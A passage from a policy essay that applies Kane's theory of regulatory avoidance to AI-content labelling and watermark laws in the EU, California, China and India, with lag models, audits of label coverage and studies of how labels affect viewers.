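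The model rules are optional. The EU introduced a broader duty to report cross-border tax arrangements in 2018, and Britain adopted the model rules in 2023. *So close and yet so far*, a working paper on the EU's duty, finds that deposits fell in EU countries with large penalties for misreporting, and that income and wealth moved to countries where advisers had fewer duties to report. Deposits also rose by $14 billion in countries that offer citizenship or residence in return for investment, which suggests that some people used these programmes to avoid the duty.

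### What a reporting duty for AI could look like

The marking and labelling laws in Europe, Asia and California do not appear to include a comparable duty to report avoidance. Lawmakers could base most of such a duty on the OECD's design.

| Element | OECD rules | Possible AI version |
|---|---|---|
| What to report | Arrangements designed to avoid bank reporting, marketed as doing so or having that effect | Services designed or marketed to remove marks or keep AI output outside the rules |
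| Who reports | Promoters, and helpers who know or should know | Removal services, advisers who sell workarounds, and providers who find that their marks have failed |
| When | Within 30 days | Within 30 days of launch, or sooner for a working attack on a mark |
| What information | How the arrangement works, its users and suppliers | How the method works, which marks it defeats and roughly how many people use it |
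| Penalty | Set by each country | Set by each country, high enough to exceed the profit |

The clearest candidates for a duty to report are the websites that offered to erase the visible logo from Sora's videos. Another is a consultant who sells shops a system of prepared AI answers designed to avoid telling customers that AI wrote them. The system may be legal, which is why a report would be useful. Providers should report too, because they are often the first to learn that a mark no longer works. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act similarly requires makers of digital products to give an early warning within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a weakness.

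In the EU the reports could go to the Commission's AI Office, which could warn national authorities and the provider whose mark is affected. The provider could then improve the mark, and the Commission could revise its guidelines much faster than lawmakers could amend the AI Act. But the provider can add a stronger mark only to new files, not to copies that people have already downloaded, just as the British law of March 2012 did not reach people who had already used the scheme.

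The trigger would need to be narrower than the OECD's. Screenshots, compression and translation can all remove a mark, so a rule based on effect would cover most image editors and translation tools. A rule covering services marketed for removing marks would be easier to apply, because officials can read the advertisements. But sellers would soon advertise "image cleaning" instead of watermark removal, so the rule would also need to cover services designed for removal. It should exempt security researchers who test marks, and publishers who rely on the exemption for text under human review.

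Britain's reference number has no obvious equivalent in transparency rules for generative AI. It works because the user of a tax scheme must file a return with the same authority that received the promoter's report. People who remove watermarks file nothing, and in the EU a private person who removes one usually breaches no legal duty. An authority could learn which removal methods exist and how popular they are, but it would have little reason to collect the names of the people who use them.

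A reporting duty would be even harder to apply to free software. If an anonymous programmer publishes a working removal tool and earns nothing from it, there is no seller with a reputation or licence to protect, and a site that hosts millions of programs cannot be expected to know what each one does. The authority could require the host to report a tool once somebody has pointed it out, but by then the tool would be public. The duty would probably work best on companies that sell workarounds to other companies, and worst on fraudsters.

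### Over-reporting, secrecy and publicity

An adviser who can be fined for failing to report, but not for reporting too much, will report when in doubt. The EU's tax reporting duty depends partly on broad principles, and International Tax Review's *Tax directors advise their board on tax crimes ahead of DAC6* describes companies that found it unreasonable to examine every transaction. From January 2021, Britain narrowed its version to arrangements that circumvent the Common Reporting Standard or hide who owns an asset, as Baker McKenzie notes. Its domestic regime had started with only two types of scheme and expanded as HMRC learned what it was missing. Starting narrow seems the better choice for AI, where nobody yet knows how many reports to expect.

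A duty to report workarounds can conflict with secrecy and with protection against self-incrimination. If a company's lawyer designed the workaround, professional secrecy may prevent the lawyer from reporting it, and the duty would have to pass to the company, as it does under the OECD's rules. A report may also contain trade secrets. Where removing a mark is itself illegal, as malicious removal is in China, a seller who reported the service would be admitting to breaking the law. The US Supreme Court held in 1968 that the government could not punish a gambler for failing to register for a gambling tax when registering would have exposed him to prosecution. A reporting duty is therefore easier to defend when it covers only lawful workarounds.

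HMRC may publish information about a scheme once it has given the scheme a reference number, or when it only suspects avoidance. This can deter buyers, who may have to repay the tax with interest. Someone who removes a watermark usually faces no similar penalty, so an official warning that a tool works could advertise it. The unproven program for removing Claude's watermark attracted wide interest even without an official warning. The AI Office would do better to keep working methods confidential while providers fix the weaknesses, and to publish only the number of reports, the kinds of method and how long each fix took.

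A seller could also present a tax authority's silence as approval. The OECD's rules state that an authority's failure to respond does not mean that it accepts the arrangement. An AI law would need the same provision, and removal services should have to show it to their customers.

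## How fast each side has moved on AI labelling, 2023 to 2026

If workarounds had to be reported, officials would learn of them sooner, but they would still have to act. In the best British case, ministers announced a change in the law eight days after a promoter disclosed a tax scheme. No government has responded that quickly to a workaround for AI labels. Websites offering to remove the logo from Sora's videos spread within about a week of the app's launch.

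The avoidance lag is the time from when a rule takes effect to when a way around it is widely used. The re-regulation lag is the time from that point to an effective official response.

### What the lags cost

Suppose that everyone obeys a new rule for A months. A workaround then becomes common, and the rule does nothing until officials answer it R months later. If every round goes the same way, the rule works for this share of the time:

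A / (A + R)

With illustrative values of A = 1 month and R = 18 months, the share is 1/19, or about 5%. Doubling A or halving R would raise it to 10%.

Most rules lose their grip gradually, so a second model lets coverage decay. Coverage here means the share of AI-made content that still carries a disclosure someone can detect. If it starts at 100% and shrinks at a constant rate k per month, then e^(−kt) is left after t months, and the average over a cycle of T months is

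(1 − e^(−kT)) / (kT)

If k is 0.2, again for illustration, coverage halves about every three and a half months. Average coverage is then about 21% if officials restore the rule every 24 months and about 58% if they restore it every six. The average depends only on k multiplied by T, the time between restorations, so it is also about 58% if k is 0.05 and officials restore the rule every 24 months. Making workarounds spread a quarter as fast therefore raises average coverage as much as restoring the rule four times as often.

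Neither formula accounts for people who never try to avoid the rule. If 60% of AI content comes from people who leave the marks alone, and only the rest loses its marks over time, average coverage is 68% with a 24-month cycle and 83% with a six-month cycle, so speed matters less. But the average doesn't show that the content losing its marks would include most of what fraudsters make.

Nobody has measured A, R or k for AI labels. Indicator's two audits come closest to tracking coverage over time, and most platforms improved between them. But Indicator did not try to remove the marks from its test files, so the audits tracked how diligent the platforms were, not how fast removal was spreading.

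### The rounds so far

The table gives the earliest date on which someone reported a workaround or breach. Widespread use comes later, if at all, so these dates understate the avoidance lag.

| Rule or promise | Start | Earliest dated workaround or breach | Later official step | What the step mainly answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China, deep-synthesis rules | 10 January 2023 | No firm date | Labelling measures, in force 1 September 2025 | Vague duties and unlabelled fakes |
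| US companies' watermarking promises | 21 July 2023 | Laboratory attacks, about October 2023 | California's act, signed 19 September 2024 | The spread of deepfakes |
| China, labelling measures | 1 September 2025 | Unlabelled posts, by February 2026 | Penalties for accounts, February 2026 | Evasion |
| OpenAI's visible logo on Sora videos | 30 September 2025 | Removal websites, about a week later | None aimed at the websites | Not applicable |
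| India, IT rules | 20 February 2026 | No firm date | Draft softened before it took effect | Industry objections |
| California, AI Transparency Act | 2 August 2026 | Missing detection tools, by 18 August 2026 | Rewritten 30 September 2026 | Outdated wording and industry feedback |
| EU, marking duty | 2 August 2026; older systems 2 December 2026 | Program advertised as removing Claude's watermark, August 2026 | None yet | Not applicable |

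In the United States, seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Meta, voluntarily promised the White House in July 2023 that they would develop watermarks or similar ways of identifying AI-made sound and pictures. They accepted no deadline or penalty, so this was the kind of self-regulation that Kane suspected of being a placebo. The promise did not cover text, so OpenAI could keep its text watermark unreleased without breaking it. By early October, a team at the University of Maryland had published attacks that removed image watermarks or forged them onto real photographs. President Biden then ordered the Commerce Department to write guidance on watermarking, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

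### California's three versions

California legislated quickly but set a late start date. According to Digital Policy Alert's *California AI Transparency Act (SB 942)*, a senator introduced the bill on 17 January 2024 and the governor signed it on 19 September. The act was due to start on 1 January 2026. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection recorded at the time that industry groups opposed the bill, including TechNet, a lobby group for technology companies.

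An amending bill, AB 853, followed in February 2025 and added duties for large platforms and makers of cameras and recorders. TechNet opposed this bill too, arguing that watermarking was too immature for prescriptive rules. The version of 17 July would also have banned software and services designed mainly to remove hidden disclosures, according to the California Senate Committee on Appropriations' *AB 853* (2025). Legislators seem to have removed that ban before the final vote, since Morgan Lewis' *New California AI Disclosure Rules Become Operative* (2026) describes the enacted law in detail and mentions no such ban.

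Senators amended the bill again on 5 September. According to the California Legislature's *AB 853* (2025), these changes added exemptions, removed several of the new duties on platforms and camera makers, and delayed the existing act. The act's start moved back seven months to 2 August 2026. Platforms got until January 2027, and makers of cameras and recorders until January 2028.

Legislators may have delayed the date to match the EU's AI Act, to give industry more time, or both. LexBlog reports that they wanted to align with the Act, and the European duties did begin on the new date. TechNet (2025) told legislators that its members were "thankful that the bill's operative dates have been delayed", but still asked them to vote against the bill because industry standards were unfinished.

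The governor signed AB 853 on 13 October 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *California AI Transparency Act (AB 853)*, about a week after sites that removed Sora's watermark made the news. The abandoned ban concerned hidden marks, so it might not have covered these sites, which erased a visible one. Still, California had apparently dropped its only provision against removal services shortly before they became popular.

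The act was in force in its original form for 59 days. On 30 September 2026 the governor signed another rewrite, SB 1000, which took effect at once. Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026) sets out the changes. The threshold of one million monthly users has gone, so providers can no longer avoid the act by keeping a generator below it or splitting one into two brands. They also no longer have to offer users a visible notice. Hidden disclosures must now follow, or work with, widely recognised industry standards, and must be permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove or tamper with, as far as technically feasible.

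The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1000* (2026) gives the reasons for the rewrite. The bill's author, Senator Josh Becker, told the committee that the 2024 wording no longer described the leading technology accurately, and that some marks could not survive compression, added noise or forgery. Visible labels could also lead people to assume that anything without one was authentic. The two earlier laws also did not fit together, because platforms would have to read only marks that met common standards, while generators could have complied with marks that did not.

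By then TechNet had moved from opposing AB 853 to supporting it if further changes were made, and it praised the bill for dropping "unfeasible" visible labels. The California Initiative for Technology & Democracy, which had sponsored the bill, objected to that change because visible notices are the easiest for consumers to use. The rewrite closed the gap left by the size threshold but removed one of the act's few benefits for people who never use a detector.

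The record contains one case of a legislator planning for avoidance. Disability Rights California asked for an exemption for tools that speak on behalf of people who cannot, since a mark on their speech could reveal a disability. Becker feared that bad actors would use an outright exemption to escape the disclosure rules, and at first offered only a note in the hidden data. The final law exempts such tools until January 2029 and sets a $50,000 penalty for providers that falsely claim the exemption.

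SB 1000 also sets a timetable for responding to one kind of circumvention. A provider that learns an identifiable business customer has altered a licensed system so that it no longer complies has 72 hours to end the licence or send a warning. The customer then has 96 hours to fix the system or stop using it. This process takes a week at most, but it starts only when the provider learns of the change, and the provider has no duty to check for such changes.

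The governor signed a narrower bill, AB 2713, on the same day (GovBuddy, *AB 2713*, 2026). AB 853 had already banned large platforms from knowingly stripping standard provenance data from uploads, starting in January 2027. The California Legislature's *AB 2713* extends this ban to files that users download. The bill was originally a response to copyright owners' worry that AB 853 might encourage piracy by allowing downloads.

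### China and India

China required labels before any of the others did. Its rules on "deep synthesis", the official term for AI-made or AI-altered media, took effect in January 2023 and prohibited removing the required marks. Regulators published a draft of more detailed measures in September 2024 and the final version in March 2025. These measures took effect in September 2025, almost 32 months after the first rules. They also banned supplying tools or services for maliciously removing the marks, a step that California considered and apparently dropped.

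China has also done the most visible enforcement. In February 2026, about five months after the measures took effect, its internet regulator announced that it had penalised more than 13,000 accounts and removed over 540,000 items in a campaign against unlabelled AI content. The figures show that many people were breaking the rule, but not whether the share of unlabelled content fell, because the regulator gave no total to compare them with.

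India moved fastest from draft to rule. The government published its proposal on 22 October 2025, issued final rules on 10 February 2026 and brought them into force ten days later. The process took four months, partly because ministers were amending rules under an existing statute and did not need parliament to pass a new one. The draft would have required labels to cover at least 10% of an image or the first 10% of an audio clip. Technology companies objected that this was impractical, and the final rules require only that labels be prominent. They also bar platforms from letting users remove or suppress labels.

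India moved quickly, but it gave companies only ten days to comply with the final text. A short re-regulation lag is of little use if nobody can meet the new rule when it starts. The draft rules had given companies some warning, but they could not know which parts would stay in the final version.

### Europe's extra four months

The EU's AI Act became law in August 2024, and its marking duty was due to begin two years later. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed amending the Act through a package that lawyers call the AI Omnibus. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026) dates the package's entry into force to 27 July 2026, six days before the marking duty began.

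Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026) explains that systems reaching the market on or after 2 August 2026 had to mark their output at once, but those already on the market had until 2 December. The Commission had proposed giving the older systems six extra months, and lawmakers granted four. The official reason, given in the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), is that providers needed time to adapt "without disrupting the market".

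This created a small opportunity for avoidance. A provider that launched an image generator on 1 August could leave its output unmarked for four months, while one that launched two days later could not. There is no public sign that any company brought a launch forward to gain the extra time.

The Commission published the final Code of Practice on 10 June, 53 days before the first deadline. Jones Day's *European Commission Publishes Final Code of Practice* (2026) notes that one kind of mark is not enough under the Code. The Maryland team had published its attacks on watermarks about 32 months earlier, so a known weakness took roughly that long to reach official technical guidance, though some of that time was spent passing the Act.

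The same Omnibus shows that the EU can react to misuse when political pressure is strong. Around New Year 2026, users of xAI's chatbot Grok produced large numbers of sexualised images of real women without their consent. The Commission's November proposal had no ban on systems that make such images. Parliament and the member states added one, citing the widespread use of these systems, and it took effect on 2 December 2026, about eleven months after the scandal. A similar response to watermark removal might take longer, because this ban was added to a bill already in progress.

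### Which changes answered avoidance

Very few of the changes above followed a workaround that many people were already using. China's penalties come closest, but they punished evasion of an existing rule, and Kane does not count that as continuing the cycle.

Other provisions anticipate circumvention. They include China's ban on removal tools, India's ban on platforms that let users suppress labels, California's penalty for false claims about assistive technology, and the EU Code's second layer of marking, which also protects marks from careless handling. In each case officials acted on a weakness they could foresee, without waiting for figures on how many people were exploiting it.

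Industry pressure explains India's smaller labels and contributed to California's delay and the loss of its visible notice. Technical unreadiness is hard to separate from this pressure, because companies usually tell legislators what is not ready. According to TechInformed's *California AI Transparency Act becomes operative*, the findings of SB 1000 state that provenance technology "is still developing". Companies had been making this argument since at least 2025, and they may well have been right. But a company that expects a postponement has less reason to finish its tools, so one delay can help cause the unreadiness that justifies the next.

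Private companies sometimes adjusted faster than governments. Meta took about two months, from May to July 2024, to rename its "Made with AI" label. *AI labels become compulsory on authentic-looking content under EU rules* (Constantin, 2026) mentions that by the end of July 2026 YouTube was automatically labelling AI-made videos, whether or not their creators declared them. Outside China, this is the most direct response to concealment. No new law required it, though the approaching European deadline may have encouraged it.

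### Enforcement to date

Outside China there has been little visible enforcement. The European Commission's AI Office and national authorities began enforcing the transparency duties on 2 August 2026 (European Commission, 2026, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*), but they do not appear to have fined anyone for unmarked output. The Commission has said that, for companies that signed the Code, it will focus on whether they keep to it. The extra time to comply ended on 2 December (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*), so by 5 December the full duty had applied for three days.

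*California's AI labeling law takes effect, testing compliance with missing detection tools* (Gonzalez, 2026) raised the problem of missing tools sixteen days after the act took effect. Only the attorney general and other public authorities can sue, and there is no sign that they have. At $5,000 a day, a provider without a detection tool from 2 August until the rewrite of 30 September could have faced about $300,000 in penalties. That is a small sum for a company with millions of users, and the provider would owe it only if the state brought a case and won.

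South Korea's promised year without fines has not yet ended. India's main sanction, the loss of a platform's legal immunity, matters only when somebody sues the platform over a user's post, so it may take years to have a visible effect.

### What the dates reveal about cause

California's legislature passed AB 853 on 12 September 2025, so the bill cannot have been a response to the Sora watermark-removal sites that appeared in October. SB 1000 came late enough to be one, but the committee's analysis cites screenshots, compression and forgery and does not mention the sites. India published its draft three weeks after Sora's launch, so the two may be connected, but Indian politicians had been worrying about deepfakes of film stars since 2023 and would probably have acted anyway.

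The starting point of a lag is also uncertain. Tools for removing image watermarks existed long before the EU required images to be marked, so the European avoidance lag could be zero or even negative. Kane's banks had to invent ways round a ceiling after it was imposed, but people who want to remove a watermark in Europe could begin with methods developed elsewhere. Measuring the lag from the law's first day would therefore make avoidance look faster to develop than it was.

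Sora's logo shows how badly the simple formula can mislead. Removal sites appeared after about a week, and nearly 14 months later no government had made a rule aimed at them, so A/(A + R) is less than 2%. Nobody has counted how many Sora videos kept their logo, but the share was surely much higher than that, because most people had no reason to pay for removal or look for a free tool. Records usually show when a workaround first appeared, but not when its use became widespread.

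On 24 August, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* (Uuk, 2026) covered Anthropic's plans for marking text. The bookmarks for the program advertised as removing Claude's watermark therefore date interest in removal to about that month but, like the earlier evidence, they do not date any successful removal.

The rounds are also not independent of one another, so when California and the EU both delay or adopt the same technical fix, this is closer to one observation than two. The chairs of the European working group on marking credited California's act with an "instrumental role" in shaping their part of the Code, according to the Office of Senator Josh Becker's *California's Landmark AI Transparency Law Took Effect August 1* (2026). California in turn moved its start date to match the European one.

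The lack of official responses is also hard to interpret because the latest rounds have barely begun. Fewer than four months passed between the Claude program and early December 2026, and even India needed four months to turn a draft into a rule in force, so it is too early to call the EU slow to respond. The lack of an EU response also does not show that none was necessary, because nobody has published a measure of how much AI content in Europe still carries its mark after ordinary use.

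## Does the theory fit AI labels?

Rules, workarounds and new rules have followed one another in AI labelling, as Kane's theory predicts, but few of the new rules answered a workaround. Whether the theory fits therefore depends on who wants to escape the labels, how easily they can do it and how much is lost when they do. Nobody appears to have published a full application of Kane to AI labelling. His writings and the evidence on marks do supply the parts of an argument, which has four premises:

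1. A transparency mandate burdens some people, who then want to escape it.
2. Ways round the mandate are cheap, and their use spreads.
3. Officials respond more slowly than avoiders move.
4. A mandate therefore works only briefly unless its authors write it for circumvention.

The argument fits people who use AI to deceive much better than it fits everyone else.

### Who bears the burden

A label can harm the person who discloses AI use. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026), a study of suspicion in online book reviews, describes 13 preregistered experiments with more than 3,000 participants. Disclosing the use of AI reduced trust in the people who disclosed it, whether or not participants already suspected it. The study also describes an experiment in which 565 people rated identical paintings as less beautiful and less meaningful when told that AI had made them. Research cited in *Drowning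 in AI Slop* (Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues, 2026) found that labelled posts can also attract less engagement. Creators who depend on views for income therefore have a reason to hide their use of AI.

The penalty for an AI label varies by setting. In *Know Your Author*, Todasco and Cesare (2026) gave 254 people a very short story and told them that a human wrote it, that AI wrote it, or nothing about who wrote it. The label made no reliable difference to how creative or enjoyable they found the story, although they thought the "human" stories had taken far longer to write. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) describes an experiment by Maurice Jakesch and colleagues with Airbnb host profiles, all written by people. Saying that AI had written a profile lowered trust in the host only when participants believed the profiles were a mix of human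 and AI writing. Most social media feeds now mix human and AI content, so the penalty probably applies where lawmakers most want labels.

The legal duty to mark content falls mainly on providers, who seem to mind it much less. On 21 September 2026 Rijsbosch, Bekavac and their co-authors made 17 images and videos with ten widely used tools, and 15 carried machine-readable signals, although systems already on the European market did not have to mark content until December. Some of the companies had other reasons to start early, since Chinese providers already had to mark their output at home. But Anthropic watermarks text worldwide even though only Europe requires it. Yew and colleagues quote the legal scholar Julie Cohen, who wrote that power "interprets regulation as damage, and routes around it". That may describe a developer facing an expensive safety duty, but it poorly describes companies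 adding a mark that costs them little and that their rivals must add too.

The people who remove marks are mostly users, and private users in Europe have no legal duty that they could be avoiding. Kane's theory can still apply, because his own main case had the same feature. Interest ceilings bound banks and thrifts, but savers defeated them by moving their money.

A bank that obeyed the ceiling lost the deposit, so it had a strong reason to invent a workaround. An AI provider that obeys the marking rule usually keeps the customer, who can strip the mark afterwards. The provider has little reason to help remove the mark and, unless a regulator asks, not much reason to prevent its removal. The workarounds come instead from outsiders, such as the websites that erased Sora's logo, and a new rule for providers would not reach those outsiders.

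### How far the workarounds have spread

Removing a label is easy, but most people keep the default settings. Rijsbosch, Bekavac and their co-authors collected 10,722 public posts from Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube in August 2026 and examined 500 of them by hand. They judged that 141 contained AI-made or 3D-rendered pictures or video, and 58% of those carried a platform's label or some other visible disclosure. Earlier audits, which used different methods, found that at best about half were labelled. On Instagram and TikTok, creators had applied roughly 40% of the labels themselves, so many people evidently accept a label that they could have left off.

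A missing label also doesn't mean that somebody avoided labelling. The researchers also uploaded their 17 generated files, unaltered, to the platforms that accepted them. After 24 hours, the platforms had labelled 36 of the 59 uploads. Instagram labelled 14 of 17 and X only seven. TikTok did not label either file from OpenAI, although both carried standard signed metadata. Nobody had tried to hide anything in these tests, so the failures come from neglect or incompatibility, and Kane's theory isn't needed to explain them.

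The theory fits better for the content that lawmakers worry about most. Four-fifths of the 500 posts came from searches for terms such as "war", "police" and "Trump". Among these the researchers found 43 deepfakes, and platforms had labelled 14 of them, or 33%. Labelling rates were generally higher for posts found through terms such as "madewithai". The researchers suggest that people who announce their use of AI are more likely to declare it and less likely to strip the signals. They could not test this, because outsiders cannot see whether a creator removed anything, and the numbers for each platform are small. But the pattern is what we would expect if the people who remove the signals are mainly those with something to gain from it.

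Some deceivers do not need a removal tool. YouTube lets creators take off a label that its own detection system has applied, but not one based on more reliable signals such as provenance metadata. This protects people whose real footage the system has wrongly flagged, but it also lets a deceiver whose file has already lost its metadata remove the label easily.

### What viewers can infer from a missing mark

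A label that honest users leave in place still informs people about the item that carries it. What it does for everything else in the feed depends on how many AI-made items carry one. Suppose that a share p of items are AI-made, that a share m of those carry a mark, and that no genuine item does. The probability that an unmarked item is AI-made is then

p(1 − m) / (p(1 − m) + 1 − p)

With p at 30%, it falls as follows:

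| Share of AI-made items with a mark | Chance that an unmarked item is AI-made |
|---|---|
| 0% | 30% |
| 33% | 22% |
| 50% | 18% |
| 90% | 4% |

Marking 50% of AI items removes less than half of the doubt about unmarked items. The hand-checked posts in *Drowning in AI Slop* are close to the example. About 28% of them were AI-made or rendered, and 58% of those were disclosed. That means roughly 14% of the undisclosed posts were also AI-made or rendered. The true figure is probably higher, because the researchers counted only clear cases and may have missed the most convincing fakes.

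Viewers seldom know what share of AI-made items is marked, and a wrong guess misleads them. If 300 of 1,000 items are AI-made and half of those are marked, 150 of the 850 unmarked items are AI-made, or about 18%. A viewer who knows the 30% overall share but thinks platforms mark 90% of AI-made items will put the chance that an unmarked item is AI-made at 4%. She will expect about 35 among the 850, less than a quarter of the true number. Her estimate would have been closer if she had ignored the labels and assumed 30%.

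The opposite mistake, underestimating how many AI-made items are marked, hurts honest people. If 90% of the AI-made items carry a mark, only 30 of the 730 unmarked ones are AI-made. A viewer who thinks the marking rate is 50% will suspect about 129, so she will doubt many more genuine photographs than she should. This mistake seems to be common. *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey in which one group saw posts where every AI-made image had a label. Afterwards, 67% of them said they had noticed AI-made images without one. The question may have prompted some of those answers, but viewers in a real feed would probably do no better.

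Even the correct average can mislead, because marks do not go missing at random. Suppose that 270 of the 300 AI-made items are harmless and 243 of those keep their marks, while only 3 of the 30 deceptive ones do. The overall marking rate is 82%. An unmarked item then has about a 7% chance of being AI-made, compared with 30% for the whole feed, but a 3.6% chance of being a deceptive fake (27 of 754), compared with 3% for the whole feed. A missing mark raises the chance that an item is a deceptive fake whenever deceptive items lack marks more often than the feed as a whole.

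### Is a partly evaded label worse than none?

Pennycook and colleagues found in 2020 that warnings on some false headlines can make false headlines without warnings look truer. In *Implied Authenticity Effect?*, Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan tested whether AI labels have a similar effect. They showed 877 German Instagram users twelve posts, six with real news photographs and six with images that AI had made or altered. One group saw no labels. In the other two groups, three of the six AI images carried a label, which said either "AI-generated" or "Misleading". Participants rated whether each event had really happened, and the researchers rescaled the ratings to run from 0 to 1.

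Both labels lowered belief in the images that carried them by about 0.09. Belief in the unlabelled images rose by 0.019, about a fifth as much. Most of that rise seems to have come from the real photographs. Belief in them rose by 0.024, which is a benefit if anything. Belief in the unlabelled AI images rose by 0.011, too little to distinguish from chance in a study of this size.

These figures allow a rough estimate of when partial labelling does more harm than good. If a share m of fakes carry a label, average belief in fakes changes by

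−0.091m + 0.019(1 − m)

This is negative when m exceeds about 17%, meaning that people then believe fakes less on average. With the smaller gain of 0.011, the threshold is about 11%. The 33% labelling rate for deepfakes in the 2026 audit is above both thresholds. Labels would still do net harm at that rate if each unlabelled fake did more than about 2.4 times as much damage as a labelled one, which is plausible if the worst deceivers are the most likely to avoid labels. The estimate also assumes that the effect on unlabelled images is the same at every marking rate, but people may trust unlabelled images more as labels become common. Pawelczyk and colleagues tested only one rate.

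Other experiments have produced mixed results on the side effect. *The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online* reports two with 11,044 participants, in which partial labelling again made unlabelled content seem more authentic. *It Works When It Works* found a total effect close to zero, because labels implied that later unlabelled images were authentic but also made people more sceptical in general, and these effects roughly cancelled out. Sacha Altay and Fabrizio Gilardi found no such spillover for text headlines. If the effect is real, explaining the system to people may not remove it. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* cites evidence that the corresponding effect of fact-checking warnings persists even when the labelling policy is explained.

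A larger worry is that viewers treat a label about an image's origin as evidence of whether the claim is true. Höltervennhoff and her co-authors showed 1,354 people in Europe and the United States 24 news posts. Half the posts made false claims, and half had AI-made images. Labels raised the share of false claims with AI images that people rejected from 82.1% to 84.9%. But they also made people more likely to reject true claims with labelled AI images and to accept false claims with ordinary photographs. Overall, people became slightly worse at telling true claims from false ones. They kept relying on the labels even when a third of the labels were wrong.

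Labels on text have similar problems. In an experiment with 433 people, Lin and Zhang found that disclosing AI use made correct science information less credible, and The Debrief reports that it made misinformation more credible. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025), which used a higher-quality sample than most studies, also found that the label made a news article seem less accurate but had few wider effects.

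Photographs taken out of context are an old and common form of deception, and even perfect AI labeling would not flag them. If labels make people less careful about such photographs, evasion is not the main problem, because this would happen even if everyone obeyed the law. Labels that are sometimes evaded are probably still better than none for showing how a picture was made. The evidence is mixed on whether they help people decide whether to believe a post, and it is least favorable for the fakes whose makers put in the most effort.

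### How quickly the rules can change

Pawelczyk and colleagues note that the EU is not due to re-examine its labelling duties until August 2028, two years after they began. But the Commission can revise the Code of Practice and its guidelines sooner, so the system as a whole can respond faster than its statutes change. There are too few dated rounds of avoidance and re-regulation so far to show how fast guidance usually follows a workaround.

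Guidance has limits, though. Regulators can use it to tell providers that a particular watermark no longer counts as robust, but not to impose a duty on the private users whom the AI Act leaves out. A company that has not signed the Code can ignore changes to it until an authority asks how else it complies. An agency that moves quickly can also lose its rule, as the IRS did with its tax notices. The legal scholar Dickinson argues in *Law Proofing the Future* that agencies turn to guidance because formal rulemaking has become so slow and risky, and that this shift makes them less transparent and accountable.

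Platforms can also respond to avoidance without waiting for officials. YouTube introduced its internal detection system in May 2026, and the share of posts with AI labels rose sharply among those uploaded from July to September, though some of that rise may come from a growing volume of AI-made video. Platforms have labelled older posts too, some perhaps years after upload. A new detector can label a fake posted in 2024 if the platform runs it over old posts. Kane's model includes officials and firms, but no party that, like a platform, can restore a rule's effect and has no strict duty to do so. Officials may be slow, as the theory assumes, but this may matter less here than it did for banks.

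### Restraint, and rules on conduct

Even if every premise about avoidance held, one could still conclude that the mandate should be repealed rather than better written. Kane wanted the government to abolish the interest ceilings instead of patching them, partly because it was unfair that the smallest savers could not escape them. AI labels can have a similar effect. An honest illustrator who declares her use of AI loses some trust, while a fraudster who strips the mark avoids that loss and may gain some credibility from everyone else's labels.

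Dickinson argues more broadly for restraint. He says new technologies provoke wonder, then fear, then legislation, and that however fast technology moves, "the law must not chase it". In his view, lawmakers cannot know enough to write detailed rules early, and the best-organised companies shape the rules that result. His example is Mississippi, where the small network Bluesky stopped operating after a state law required social media platforms to verify users' ages. He would rely on general laws about fraud, injury and contract, which courts can apply to new tools case by case.

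The record on labelling partly supports him. California had to rewrite its act because the 2024 wording no longer matched the technology, and industry lobbying weakened both its law and India's. Small providers may also struggle to supply two kinds of mark and a free detector.

But the comparison with the ceilings is weaker than it looks. A ceiling prevented a trade that the bank and the saver both wanted, so removing the ceiling made both better off. A label serves the viewer, who is outside the transaction and would lose information if the law disappeared. Höltervennhoff and her co-authors found that about 76% of the participants who had seen labels wanted them on real platforms. General law also mostly acts after the harm and needs a defendant, so it doesn't help a viewer find out whether footage of an explosion is real when its maker is anonymous and has defrauded nobody.

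Others would keep new rules but aim them at harmful conduct, which is clearly the better approach for some harms. A sexualised image of a real woman injures her even if everyone who sees it knows it is fake, so the EU banned systems that make such images rather than rely on labels. Labels may not do much against persuasion either. In *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2026) showed 1,601 Americans an AI-written message about a public policy. It was about as persuasive whether they thought an AI model or a human expert had written it, and more than nine in ten believed the label they saw. Clark and Lewandowsky, in *The Continued Influence of AI-Generated Deepfake Videos Despite Transparency Warnings*, found that deepfakes still influenced viewers who had received a warning.

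Rules on conduct are also harder to avoid because they can cover the private users whom Article 50 exempts, and they still apply after the mark has gone. Kane thought a rule needs strong public disapproval of what it bans, and conduct rules come closer to having it, since most people condemn fraud and sexual fakes and hardly anyone condemns an unlabelled holiday picture. But people will also try to evade a ban on conduct, just as they do a labelling rule, and investigators may need a surviving mark to find out which tool a fraudster used. The two kinds of rule serve different purposes, and if conduct rules replaced labels, honest viewers would not be told where content came from.

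*From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* (Paz, 2025) argues, much as Kane does, that companies adapt to AI rules, so harm moves to less visible places while compliance appears to improve. Paz reaches the opposite conclusion from Dickinson, proposing that regulators treat each rule as an experiment, monitor how people respond and revise it repeatedly. The white paper covers AI regulation in general and has no data on labels. Paz and Dickinson disagree about whether agencies can learn from experience faster than the companies they regulate can influence them, and neither has measured this.

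### What would count against the theory

The case for applying Kane to AI labels would be weaker if the marking rate stayed level or rose for several years without new rules. The latest audit offers slight evidence of this, although the European duty was only weeks old when the researchers collected their posts. A fair test would have to follow files that started with a mark, because improvements in a platform's detector can hide a rise in removals.

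The difference in how often platforms label harmless and deceptive content matters as much as the average rate. If platforms came to label deepfakes about war and elections as often as holiday posters, the people with most to gain from avoiding the rule would not be avoiding it. If the rates stayed low only because platforms failed to read marks still in the files, the remedy would be better enforcement, and the theory would add little.

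Officials could also respond faster than Kane expected. If the Commission regularly revised its Code within a few months of a published attack, before many people were using that attack, Kane's premise that regulators respond slowly would not hold, even with the statute unchanged.

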